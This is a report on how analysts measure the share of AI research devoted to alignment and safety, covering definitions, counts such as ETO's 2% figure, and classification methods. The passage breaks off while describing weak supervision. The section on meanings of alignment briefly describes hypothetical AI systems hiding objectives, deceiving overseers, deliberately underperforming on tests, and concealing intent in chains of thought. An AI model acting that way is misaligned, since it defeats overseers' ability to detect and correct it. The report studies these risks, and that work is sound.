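# Measuring the priority of AI alignment in national and institutional research agendas

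## What a research agenda is and why people count its topics

A research agenda is the set of questions that an institution intends to investigate or wants others to investigate. Governments, charitable funders, companies and universities all have agendas for artificial intelligence. Analysts try to measure how much of these agendas is devoted to AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that their developers or users intend. They usually collect plans, grants or papers, sort them by topic, and report what fraction concerns alignment or the wider field of AI safety. AI safety also includes robustness, explainability and bias, and analysts draw the line between alignment and the wider field in different places.

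The case for alignment research starts from how developers train AI systems. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a well-meaning developer can end up with a system that pursues the wrong goal. First, training rewards a system for scoring well on a signal that usually leaves out part of what the developer wanted, so the system learns to meet the goal as specified rather than as intended. Second, training data never cover every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may pursue something undesirable in unfamiliar conditions. The paper warns that people may be unable to control a highly capable autonomous system once it has such a goal.

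How high this work should rank is a separate, disputed question. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a struggle between two camps over public attention and funding. "AI ethics" researchers have mostly worked on injustice and harms AI already causes, while "AI safety" researchers have mostly tried to anticipate risks from more capable systems.

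Both camps can cite surveys of AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts, 70% of respondents thought that society should prioritise safety research more than it does. In a later round, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported. By contrast, in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, while malicious use was the most common worry at about 11%. They also object that asking for a probability of extinction treats researchers as forecasters and hides how unsure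 they are.

These results are compatible, because a researcher can want more safety research than there is now and still worry most about criminals using chatbots. Whether respondents want more also depends on how much safety research they believe is already being done, which is one reason to try to measure the actual amount.

### Plans, calls, grants and papers

"Research agenda" can mean a plan, a call for funding applications, a set of grants, or a body of published work. A hypothetical project helps to distinguish them. Suppose a university team wants to build an AI controller for an electricity grid. The controller must always let a human operator override it or switch it off, even when an override lowers the score it learned to maximise. Specialists call this property interruptibility. It counts as alignment under the definition above because the system has to respect a limit that its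 operators set.

A **research roadmap** is a document in which a government or scientific body lists the research it wants. Suppose a national roadmap has a chapter on AI safety that deals only with chatbots, and a chapter on energy with one line about dependable control of power networks. An analyst who counts chapters will file the power network problem under energy, if the analyst finds it at all. Even an explicit mention would not show how much the government cares about the topic relative to the others on its list. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists to rate research directions, notes that several good overviews of the field do not rank them, including the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities.

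A **call for proposals** is a funder's invitation to apply for money to work on set themes. The energy ministry issues one for "reliable AI in critical infrastructure". It does not contain the word "alignment", but the team's idea fits, so the team applies. A funder may also invite alignment research by name but fund none because it receives no application that its reviewers like.

A **funding portfolio** is the set of grants, contracts and programmes that a funder pays for. Suppose a team wins €2 million for a project in which a quarter of the work concerns overriding the AI system and the rest concerns forecasting demand. The public record contains only a title, "AI for grid balancing", and a short summary. One analyst will count the whole grant as alignment research, another will count a quarter of it, and a third, who reads only titles, will count none.

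**Publications** are what comes out, often years after the roadmap. The team writes a theoretical paper on interruptibility, an engineering paper on tests with a real grid, and a report on weaknesses in the controller that the grid company keeps confidential. The fate of each now depends on the rules of whoever is counting:

- Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out papers tied to one field of application, and their example of such a paper happens to be safe AI for electrical grids. The engineering paper would go.
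- Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched for "interruptibility" or "corrigibility" together with "AI" and "risk". The theoretical paper would count if the team used those words, and would drop out if it wrote "operator override" throughout.
- CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, left "distributional shift" off its list of keywords because researchers use the phrase across many areas of machine learning. It means a change between the conditions of training and those of use. A paper on how the controller copes with unfamiliar weather could slip past for that reason, unless another keyword caught it.

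Topic counts all miss confidential reports, which is a particular problem for alignment. Juric and colleagues point out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the older organisations in the field, had decided for security reasons not to publish most of its work, and that many ideas circulate only in blogs and their comments.

### Shares and priorities

The figure that analysts usually report is a share:

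share = items counted as alignment or safety research ÷ all AI research items in the chosen set

Suppose the ministry in the example funds 200 AI grants worth €400 million (the denominator), and an analyst finds 6 alignment grants worth €10 million among them (the numerator). Alignment's share is then 3% of the grants and 2.5% of the money. If the analyst also counts the grid project, the shares rise to 3.5% and 3%. Suppose a second analyst keeps the original 6 grants but removes from the denominator 100 grants that only apply existing AI tools to other subjects. The share of grants then rises from 3% to 6% without any new funding.

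Most readers want to know about priority, which a topic's share measures at best indirectly. An institution's **stated priority** is the importance it gives a topic in documents such as roadmaps and calls. Its **revealed priority** is the importance an observer infers from where it puts money, staff, computing power or publications. Publications are less direct evidence of revealed priority than portfolios, because an institution may pay for work it never publishes.

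Computing power is a good case for comparing stated and revealed priorities, because AI companies have too little of it and every use competes with the others. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligent systems (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). This stated priority covered only the computing power secured by 2023, so if the company's total later grew fivefold, keeping the promise exactly would take 4% of the new total. To measure the revealed priority, an outsider would have to see what the chips were used for. Gan observes that computing power is easy to detect and quantify, but that it is harder to tell safety research from research on making models more capable, and that genuine safety work can itself make models more capable.

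Safety's share also depends on the denominator. The economic model in the same paper assumes, for illustration, a laboratory that uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Safety then receives 5% of all computing power, but about 9% of the computing power used for research. Both figures are accurate, so a critic could cite the lower one and a spokesman the higher one.

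### From keyword searches to "only 2%"

In January 2020, Juric and colleagues at the University of Zagreb made an early attempt to count the whole field, searching Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for publications from 1985 to 2019. They wrote a keyword query for each of about a dozen topics, tested it on Scopus, and adjusted the wording until 90% of the results they sampled were on topic. They called this percentage purity, though it is more commonly called precision. It doesn't measure how many relevant papers a query missed. For instance, the query for value alignment required the words "artificial" and "ethics" as well as either "value alignment" or "alignment problem", and a purely technical paper could easily lack one of them.

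They found strong growth from 2015 onwards, mostly in interpretability and explainable AI, which are methods for showing people why a system gave the answer it did. AI policy had hardly any literature before 2018, and reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward signal, drew few papers. Some of what they counted as technical safety looks like ordinary machine learning with easily interpreted models. The journal with the most articles was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and "decision trees" and "fuzzy systems" each appeared as a keyword about a thousand times.

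The Zagreb study gave counts by topic but no total for AI research, so it did not show what share of that research each topic made up. It concluded that value alignment was the most important topic in the long term. It based this conclusion on an argument rather than on the count, in which value alignment was one of the smaller topics. The study argued that systems more capable than people would have no incentive to do harm if their goals matched ours, and that other approaches could offer few guarantees if the goals did not match.

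The well-known figure that safety makes up only 2% of AI research comes from *The state of global AI safety research*, published in 2024 by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project within CSET. ETO estimated that about 30,000 articles on AI safety came out between 2017 and 2022, which at 2% implies a total of about 1.5 million AI articles. Safety output grew by 315% over the period. The definition of safety was broad, and prominent research clusters included algorithmic fairness and gender bias, so alignment in the narrower sense must have had a smaller share still. The count left out articles solely in Chinese and all non-public research. ETO's update a year later, *Still a drop in the bucket*, again found a share of about 2%, because AI research as a whole had grown too.

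ETO gave the study exclusively to the news site Semafor, which ran it in April 2024 as a story about more talk of safety than hard data, "raising questions about public and private sector priorities". Semafor added that safety was the subject of 5% of AI papers by American authors and 1% of those by Chinese authors. ETO also reported that 40% of safety articles had American authors and 12% had Chinese authors. The first two figures are shares of each country's AI research, while the second two are shares of the world's AI safety research. Only the first two bear on how much of its effort a country gives to safety, because a country with a very large AI sector could publish the most safety papers in the world while devoting little of its research to the subject.

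Semafor gave several reasons for caution. It disclosed that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity whose main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, is a prominent advocate of AI safety. The reporter noted that not all safety research ends up in public papers, that companies would say they build safety into their ordinary work, and that 30,000 papers is a lot for such a young technology. He also quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that safety would one day be "mostly what we think about" at the company, and noted that OpenAI was not a major contributor in the Georgetown data. Altman's statement doesn't match OpenAI's publication record, but a company that publishes little would show the same mismatch however much safety work it did.

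DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reported ETO's count with less of this caution. It described safety as a tiny minority of "the industry's research focus", although the count also covered universities, which were among the largest producers of the research. The article did mention that big companies keep extensive safety research to themselves, but it still concluded that universities, governments, companies and funders needed to put more effort and money into AI safety. That conclusion requires a view about how much safety research is enough, which ETO's count of articles does not provide.

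### Who uses the figures

Advocates of more funding are the most visible users of these counts. In a paper published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio and colleagues cited the CSET and ETO work for an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications are on safety. They also called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The two figures are not directly comparable, though readers naturally compare them. One is a share of papers and the other a share of money, and the third of the budget would also pay for work on biased systems and on defences against AI-assisted attacks. The call for more money may well be right, but the size of the gap is unknown until somebody measures current and proposed safety work in the same unit.

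Advocates also compare governments. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* compared national budgets for AI safety institutes. It found no stated duration for the European Union's initial budget and assumed five years, so any yearly figure for the EU depends on that assumption.

Critics of the field also count topics, usually with a different denominator. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compared 2,182 safety papers with 4,226 ethics papers and found that three topics accounted for 72% of the safety papers: interpretability, red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults) and alignment training. Only about 1% of the safety papers studied people. The paper's criticism is that safety research is narrow, whatever its size. *Brainrot* (2026) put safety at about 12% of papers at leading AI venues in 2025, up from about 9% in 2022, and argued that this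 growing literature was overlooking deskilling and addiction.

Funders use counts to find important topics that few people work on. A count can show which topics few people work on, but not which ones are important. *Expert Survey* tried to identify the important ones by having specialists rate 105 research areas for importance and for how likely work on them was to succeed.

Governments may eventually need to measure the share of resources that goes to safety research in order to enforce rules about it. Gan describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that would require AI developers to devote a minimum share of their computing power to transparent safety research. A regulator enforcing the rule would have to decide which work counts as transparent safety research, and a developer short of chips would have strong reason to argue for a broad definition.

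## What counts as alignment research

Any count of alignment research depends on what it includes, and the published counts use different criteria. A paper on making image classifiers harder to fool is safety research in one count and ordinary engineering in another. Researchers also use the word "alignment" for at least three different aims.

### ETO's broad definition

ETO needed a definition that people could apply consistently to a very large collection of papers. With help from specialists at CSET, it settled on work whose main purpose is to make AI systems do their "intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. The definition specifies real-world conditions because a system's laboratory results may not carry over to actual use, where data and demands can differ and some people will feed the system malicious inputs.

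Alignment research normally includes ten kinds of work. One is alignment with human values and intentions. Two closely related kinds are reward specification, which means getting a system to implement goals that its designers stated badly or not at all, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. The other seven are robustness, explainability, undesired bias, testing and verification in the setting where a system will operate, building a specific conception of fairness into a system, cooperation between AI systems and people, and surrounding measures such as user training and governance.

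ETO's definition of safety research excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, which lets developers train models without exposing personal data. It also excludes research agendas and studies of AI research, so neither a national roadmap full of alignment problems nor a study of how many alignment papers exist would count. Most public policy work is excluded too, even when it discusses AI safety, because it usually aims to change other people's incentives rather than directly work out how to build or deploy a safer system.

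ETO applies the same test of directness to philosophy. An article on methods for making a system follow utilitarian values would probably count as alignment research, but one arguing that developers should adopt utilitarianism because it is the best moral theory probably would not.

What counts depends largely on whose intentions define the "intended functions". Developers seldom write these down, so ETO assumes that they do not intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. For instance, the designers of a credit-scoring system presumably do not intend it to discriminate illegally by race. If it does, it is failing at its intended function, so the definition covers bias. ETO counts only side effects that follow directly from what a deployed system does, which excludes slower social effects. For example, it considers research on whether widespread AI might eventually destabilise certain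 types of government too remote.

ETO says the definition is deliberately broad and warns that readers who care mostly about longer-term dangers may have a different body of research in mind.

### Frontier safety

The narrower alternative starts from the dangers of highly capable systems. *Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, puts each conference paper into exactly one of four classes. The safety class covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, including the risk that AI helps people make biological or nuclear weapons. The ethics class covers harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The third class, reliability and explainable AI, covers robustness, uncertainty and explanation for "narrow or deployed models", where a narrow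 model is one built for a limited task. The fourth class, general machine learning, covers everything else.

Some topics fall into more than one class, so the two authors wrote rules for them:

- Interpretability belongs to safety if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if the model is a toy. Explanations meant for the people a decision affects belong to ethics, and explanations added afterwards to a narrow model belong to reliability.
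- Resistance to deliberate attack is a reliability topic for narrow vision models and a safety topic for language models and agents.
- Privacy-preserving learning is ethics, but research on extracting training data from a large language model is safety.
- Social bias in language models is ethics, unless a paper treats it mainly as a frontier-safety problem, for example by testing the guardrails of a chatbot.

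Silva and Oduro are critics of the field and do not defend this boundary as the right one. They adopted it because leading AI companies use it in their safety frameworks to determine which risks trigger action. They also wanted to stop general gains in reliability from passing as safety research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a count posted on the forum LessWrong, uses nearly the same four classes and describes the border between frontier safety and the neighbouring classes as "inherently fuzzy".

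Most frontier safety research falls within ETO's broader category of AI safety, but the frontier class can also include papers on AI policy, strategy and forecasting, and the welfare of AI systems. ETO would probably reject much of this work. An analyst therefore can't subtract a frontier count from a broad count to measure the rest of AI safety, even if both counts were drawn from the same set of papers.

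### Safety and ethics as separate fields

Some researchers have counted safety research to compare it with AI ethics research, so they need definitions that separate the two. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) defines safety as the technical work of ensuring that advanced AI systems are robust, reliable and behave as intended. This includes value alignment, interpretability and avoiding catastrophic risks. It defines ethics as work on the societal, moral and philosophical implications of AI, including fairness, accountability, privacy, governance and the moral status of AI. Roytburg and Miller would therefore classify a paper on whether an AI system could have interests of its own as ethics, whereas Silva and Oduro have a safety category for AI welfare.

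Silva and Oduro covered many of the same conferences as Roytburg and Miller, and compared the two classifications on 4,317 matched papers. The classifications agreed well on ethics. Silva and Oduro gave that label to 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, however, Silva and Oduro classed only 27% as frontier safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. This is partly because Roytburg and Miller counted robustness and verification as safety, and partly because some papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning.

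Word choice alone decides some cases. Roytburg and Miller score each paper they keep by the proportion of its matching keywords that come from the safety list. That list includes "corrigibility" and "AI control", while "meaningful human control" and "human-in-the-loop" are on the ethics list. The grid controller team's paper would lean towards safety if the team wrote that operators could always override the controller because it was corrigible, but towards ethics if they wrote that operators had meaningful human control.

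Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh relied more on where papers came from. Their ethics set is the full proceedings of two conferences, AIES and FAccT. They knew of no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they built the safety set from an earlier collection and the output of 35 laboratories and selected individuals, after removing papers that were not about safety. Under this method, a frontier safety paper published at FAccT would count as ethics. This affects few papers, as Silva and Oduro found only 63 on frontier safety in six years of AIES, FAccT and a smaller conference. The way the safety set was selected matters more, since research on the same problems by a university group outside the selected list could be missing altogether.

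### Three meanings of "alignment"

In *Position*, a conference paper on competing uses of the term "alignment", Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue that its meaning is not settled. This report has so far assumed that it is, and has treated alignment as one item within safety. They describe alignment as a relation between two things, and identify three answers to the question of what each author wants to align, and with what.

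Task Reliability means that a system's measurable behaviour on particular tasks matches what its developers intend. A system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of fully competent ones. OpenAI used "aligned" in this sense in its paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which described language models that give untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers as not aligned with their users.

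Social Judiciousness means that a system does not create or worsen undesirable trends in society in the setting where people use it. What must be aligned includes the institutions and habits around the model, and the standard comes from outside the company. For example, a recommender is reliable but misaligned in this sense if it maximises clicks exactly as its owner wished but makes its users more polarised.

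Takeover Avoidance concerns future systems more capable than people. Such a system is misaligned if it steers the world towards outcomes that people do not want, and researchers particularly fear that it would hide its objective until nobody could stop it. This is the oldest of the three uses. According to Jha and colleagues, the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in research on this problem and later spread to industry and the rest of academia.

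Alignment, in the sense of intended goals and limits, is closest to Task Reliability. It is narrower because a system that has the right goal but fails for lack of skill is unreliable without being misaligned.

Jha and colleagues also claim that the three aims compete, so an intervention can advance one and set back another. For example, people worried about misinformation will welcome training a chatbot to invent fewer facts, but people worried about takeover may object. More accurate models can also understand their own situation better, which would help a system with hidden aims deceive its overseers or deliberately underperform on tests. This argument requires that the training increases such abilities and that no countermeasure easily cancels the effect. Jha and colleagues measure neither, but they list the rate at which reducing invented facts strengthens abilities relevant to scheming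 as a question for future experiments.

Another of their examples is better supported. Many models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Training a model to keep objectionable passages out of its chain of thought makes it look better to users, but may leave the bad behaviour in place and teach the model to hide its intent. They cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues for this. Because the training removes evidence that a supervisor would want to see, the conflict does not depend on a general rise in competence.

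They also give OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models as an example of better performance on chosen tasks coming with more failures elsewhere, because these models invented facts more often than an earlier one. But they also list reducing invented facts as an example of Task Reliability, so the trade-off seems to be within one meaning of alignment.

Jha and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion from their examples, which show conflicts between some methods, and perhaps competition for money and researchers, but not that the goals exclude each other. They reason that if any intervention helps one aim and harms another, no single ideal can unite the two, and they compare the aims to "red all over" and "green all over". But a drug can help the heart and damage the kidneys, and both organs are still part of a person's health. A system could likewise be dependable, good for society and free of any drive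 to take control, all at the same time. Because almost nobody wants a takeover, Jha and colleagues also infer that researchers who put another aim ahead of avoiding one must find it implausible. But a researcher could find takeover plausible and still think they should work first on injustices happening now.

The best objection to the paper is that social aims and the avoidance of takeover rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues admit that filtering training data can serve both without making models much less useful, and that independent testing of models may be valuable on every view. They answer that "testing" is ambiguous in the same way, since an auditor might check for demographic bias when the client was worried about a model copying itself, or the other way round. They ask for evidence that the aims mostly agree. That request is fair, but nobody has measured how often the aims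 conflict either.

A company could double its spending on training chatbots to follow instructions and truthfully report that it had doubled its alignment research, while its work on preventing AI takeover stayed the same. This would mislead readers even if neither kind of work hindered the other.

### Six hard cases

The table applies the definitions to six kinds of research on which they disagree. It also includes a definition from *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper which proposes that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. Few of the definitions explicitly address all six kinds, so many verdicts are interpretations of their general wording. "Depends" means that the verdict depends on the individual paper's purpose.

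| Definition | Human feedback to make a chatbot more helpful | Interpretability | Adversarial examples for image classifiers | Unlearning | Social bias in language models | Verification of self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goals and limits | Yes | Depends | No | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| ETO | Probably | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes |
| *Whose Safety?* | Depends | Mostly | No (reliability) | Depends | Rarely (ethics) | No (reliability) |
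| Roytburg and Miller, safety | Probably | Yes | Probably | Depends | No (ethics) | Depends |
| *What Is AI Safety?* | No | Depends | Depends | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Task Reliability | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Social Judiciousness | No | Depends | No | Depends | Yes | Rarely |
| Takeover Avoidance | No | Depends | No | Depends | No | No |

Training on human feedback is probably the most important case because there is so much of it. People compare a chatbot's answers, a second model learns which answers they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to score well with that second model. The technique began as safety research. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of research directions in the field, reports that the yearly number of preprints on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the rise to its having "stopped being a safety topic" and become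 standard practice. An analyst who counts all of this work will find very rapid growth in alignment research, but much of it will be ordinary product development. Silva and Oduro have a category for alignment training, but they require safety to be at least as important as a paper's other goals, so their count should exclude a paper that only makes a chatbot more pleasant to use.

Almost every definition includes interpretability, but for different reasons. People concerned about takeover want to see whether a model has a hidden objective, while people concerned about social effects may want a rejected loan applicant to understand the decision. ETO includes both kinds of work. The frontier definition includes the first but would usually exclude the second as ethics.

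Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misreads them. ETO explicitly lists them under robustness. Silva and Oduro count an attack on an image classifier as a reliability problem and a similar attack on a chatbot as a safety problem. Their distinction depends on whether a highly capable general system is involved, not on the danger, since a misread road sign can also kill people. Under the definition based on intended goals and limits, a fooled classifier has made an error of perception, but its goal is unchanged.

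Unlearning means removing particular information or abilities from a trained model. Almost every definition classifies it by purpose, though the technique may be identical. Removing knowledge of how to make a pathogen fits frontier safety and plausibly fits ETO's definition. Removing a person's medical records at her request looks like privacy research, which ETO mostly excludes and the other two counts treat as ethics. A reader could not tell the purpose from a title such as "Efficient unlearning for large models".

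The definitions differ most on social bias. It is central to Social Judiciousness and is on ETO's list, but it is outside Takeover Avoidance. Under Task Reliability, it matters only if the developers want an unbiased system. Counts that compare safety with ethics mostly classify it as ethics.

Finally, verifying self-driving cars is safety research in the everyday sense. ETO also counts it as safety, since its list includes testing and verification. The frontier definition would class it as reliability. Roytburg and Miller include "formal verification" and "autonomous systems" among their safety keywords but exclude papers that merely apply AI to another domain, so they are more likely to count a paper on proving properties of neural networks than one on road tests. A proof that a car's software never exceeds limits set by its makers also fits the definition based on intended goals and limits.

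### "Trustworthy", "responsible" and "secure" AI

Official documents often use the terms "trustworthy", "responsible" or "secure" AI instead of "alignment". Counting these terms as alignment will usually give the wrong number, because each also covers a good deal of other work, and researchers disagree about whether that work counts as alignment.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use "responsible AI" as an umbrella term for AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller list "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI" as ethics keywords, alongside "AI regulation" and "algorithmic accountability". A programme under either name could spend all its money on checking hiring software for bias, which would be useful but would not address whether capable systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Such programmes can also include alignment research, so an analyst who ignores all of them will miss some of it.

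*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as the avoidance of unintended harm in non-adversarial settings, whereas security deals with attackers. A model perfectly protected against theft and tampering could still pursue the wrong goal, and a well-aligned model could run on a badly protected server. Not all analysts draw this line. ETO includes malicious inputs, and the frontier definition includes "securing" systems against misuse. Roytburg and Miller excluded traditional cybersecurity but counted 112 of the 130 papers from a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning as either safety or ethics.

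Even an official text that uses the word "alignment" may not make clear what it means. The European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent", and Jha and colleagues complain that its discussion of auditing does not distinguish between the three meanings. An auditor could defend testing a model for demographic bias as a test of alignment, or testing whether it can copy itself to other computers, although the two require quite different methods.

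Ready-made categories have the same problem. *AI CV top conference paper distribution* (2026), a tally of conference papers, lists an official subject area called "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". Counting the whole area as alignment would include a lot of fairness and privacy research, but excluding it would miss the alignment papers. The tally also has no official category for 32% of the papers. The only reliable method is to ignore the heading and read what a programme funds or a paper does, but this takes much longer.

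### Whose harms count

The boundary between safety and ethics is also politically contested. Roytburg and Miller describe each side's main complaint. Many ethics researchers think that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from harms that marginalised groups suffer now. Some engineers object that demands for justice or inclusivity are hard to translate into changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller themselves think the fields complement each other, since ethics researchers' work on transparency and safety researchers' work on interpretability both deal with opaque systems. Jha and colleagues consider plans to unify the fields premature until it is clear whether their aims conflict.

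Critics say that adopting a narrow definition means taking a side in this dispute. Silva and Oduro argue that it means deciding whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose is merely bias. Their best evidence concerns harm done by safety measures. Several studies found that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, work against speakers of African American English, yet the researchers framed these studies as ethics. The consequences extend to company policy, where most safety frameworks have no threshold that requires action when a model discriminates, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover discrimination in some form. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard extend the complaint to harms that affect everybody. They follow the political scientist Deborah Stone in treating the definition of a problem as a political act. At the leading technical conferences, they found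 only two papers on addiction to AI systems and none on the loss of skills through relying on AI.

*What Is AI Safety?* concludes that safety should cover all harms from AI. The paper's argument is that this broad concept would be the best one for people to have, because it shows how work on bias, misinformation and privacy continues the work that the field has always treated as central.

One objection to a broad definition is that it hides what many readers want to measure. If "safety" includes fair credit scoring, dependable cars and the prevention of AI takeover, the total can grow for years while research on takeover does not. Even the frontier class is too broad to measure that research well. Of the 2,182 papers Silva and Oduro placed in it, only 28 were mainly about controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk.

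Their own criticism also depends on the narrow boundary. They could find that no frontier safety paper names Black communities only because they had separated frontier safety from ethics. Under a broad definition, the studies of racial bias would have filled the gap. They admit that the separation makes part of the result true by construction. As a check, they looked at the words authors used, regardless of how they had classified each paper, and found that only 3 of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety. They also warn against reading their results as a case for absorbing research on race into safety on safety's existing terms.

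The narrow definition is better for measurement, provided that the analyst also publishes the neighbouring classes. Silva and Oduro intend to release their labels so that anyone who prefers a broader definition can add the reliability papers back in. The objection still holds where an institution allocates money or attention based on the word "safety", because a harm classified under another name may get neither.

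Neither a broad nor a narrow boundary deals well with research that belongs on both sides. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when one field takes fairness and the other takes alignment, problems at the intersection can be neglected. One example is a safety filter that treats a dialect as abuse. A count that gives every paper exactly one class will record research on it under only one field. Roytburg and Miller allowed for mixed papers, and 609 of the 6,442 they kept, or 9.5%, matched keywords from both fields.

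## How papers and grants are sorted by topic

After choosing a definition, an analyst has to apply it to thousands of documents. The main methods are searching for keywords, grouping papers by what they cite, training a model on rough labels, and having a language model read each abstract.

The grid controller project can serve as a test of all four. Suppose the funder's database gives this summary of the €2 million grant:

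> We will develop a machine-learning controller for regional power grids with a high share of wind and solar. In year one, we will collect and time-align sensor data from 40 substations. The controller will then learn to forecast demand and schedule storage. We will also train it to always accept operator overrides, even when an override lowers its score.

About a quarter of the work is alignment research, and only the last sentence describes it. The word "alignment" appears, but it means matching the times of readings from different sensors.

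### Keyword search

In a keyword search, an analyst lists words and phrases, often with help from specialists, and a program returns every document whose title or abstract contains one of them. The method takes few resources, and a reader can see exactly why each document was included.

"Alignment" is a particularly bad search term. *Whose Safety?* points out that it can also mean image registration, which is lining up pictures of the same scene. Geneticists use "sequence alignment" for lining up stretches of DNA to compare them. A search for "alignment" would find the grid project because of its sensors, even if the team dropped the work on overrides.

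More specific phrases produce fewer false hits but miss more relevant work. The keyword list in CSET's 2022 study includes "AI alignment", "corrigibility", "human feedback" and "fail-safe", none of which is in the grid summary. Even this list brought in irrelevant work that CSET had to remove, such as research on spelling correction, which probably matched because "error correction" was on the list.

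*A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*, published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts a government-funded project as AI-related if its abstract contains one core term, such as "machine learning", or two non-core terms, such as "neural network", which can also refer to a brain. The OECD team started with two existing lists of terms, then searched AI journals and the grant databases for related ones, removing the vaguest along the way. It found related terms using word embeddings, which represent words as numbers so that words with similar uses get similar numbers.

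An alignment version of this rule might treat "corrigibility" as core and both "alignment" and "override" as non-core. The grid project would then count, although one of its two matches would still refer to the sensors.

Keyword lists can also become outdated. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) warn of this in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, and add that the lists take a lot of time to develop and maintain. CSET's list contains neither "red-teaming" nor "jailbreak", a term for tricking a chatbot into ignoring its rules. Red-teaming has since become the second-largest topic in Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers.

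### Citation clusters

Papers on the same problem tend to cite each other, so a program can group them by their citations without looking at the words they use. CSET has done this for much of the world's scientific literature. To find research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (teaching a system what its goal should be, usually through interaction with people), CSET narrowed down these clusters in three steps:

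1. It selected the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained one of its keywords and at least half were about AI.
2. Its analysts read the titles of 20 to 30 prominent recent papers in each cluster and kept the 13 clusters that seemed to focus on a safety topic.
3. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13 and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% of the papers were relevant. This left eight clusters containing 15,197 papers.

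The 5% threshold is deliberately low so that a few papers with the right keywords are enough to flag a cluster. The analysts can then find related papers in the cluster that use different words, which a keyword search would miss.

The drawback is that each cluster is counted or excluded as a whole. CSET estimated that only about 12,500 of the 15,197 papers were relevant. Relevant papers in other clusters were missed, such as work on reward learning that mostly cites ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. CSET also found a cluster that included "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that turned worries about advanced AI into technical research problems. Less than half of that cluster was about AI, so it failed the test, and CSET described it in an appendix but left it out of the total. The total therefore omits one of the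 field's best-known papers, though the cluster also held a lot of futurism and philosophy.

Reward learning fitted the method worst. Many papers in those clusters were about robots that copy human demonstrations, and the goal was often just to make robots respond better to individual users. CSET included this work but called the decision borderline.

Clusters also change as new papers cite old ones. A major update in August 2021 replaced all eight clusters before CSET published the study, so CSET listed the closest match for each in the new map. Anyone who repeats such a count every year has to separate growth in the research from changes in the clusters.

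Grants pose a more basic problem because a grant summary has no reference list. An analyst has to rely on the papers that the grant produced, which some databases link to the grant. Eweje, Byun and colleagues (2022), in *Translatability Analysis of National Institutes of Health–Funded Biomedical Research*, used such links to collect citation data on papers from AI-related awards. The grid team's engineering paper would mostly cite research on power systems and probably land in a cluster with little AI research. The theoretical paper on overrides might join a reward-learning cluster, but only years after the funder awarded the grant.

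### Weak supervision

ETO uses weak supervision for its AI safety counts, including the 2% figure. An ordinary classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled by hand. Weak supervision replaces most of this labelling with rough rules that are unreliable individually but more useful together. ETO's *Documentation* describes the steps.

ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles that seemed likely to be relevant and labelled each as AI safety or not, using the definition they had developed with CSET. They added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles, then set aside 15% of the combined collection for developing rules, 15% for checking the result and 70% for training.

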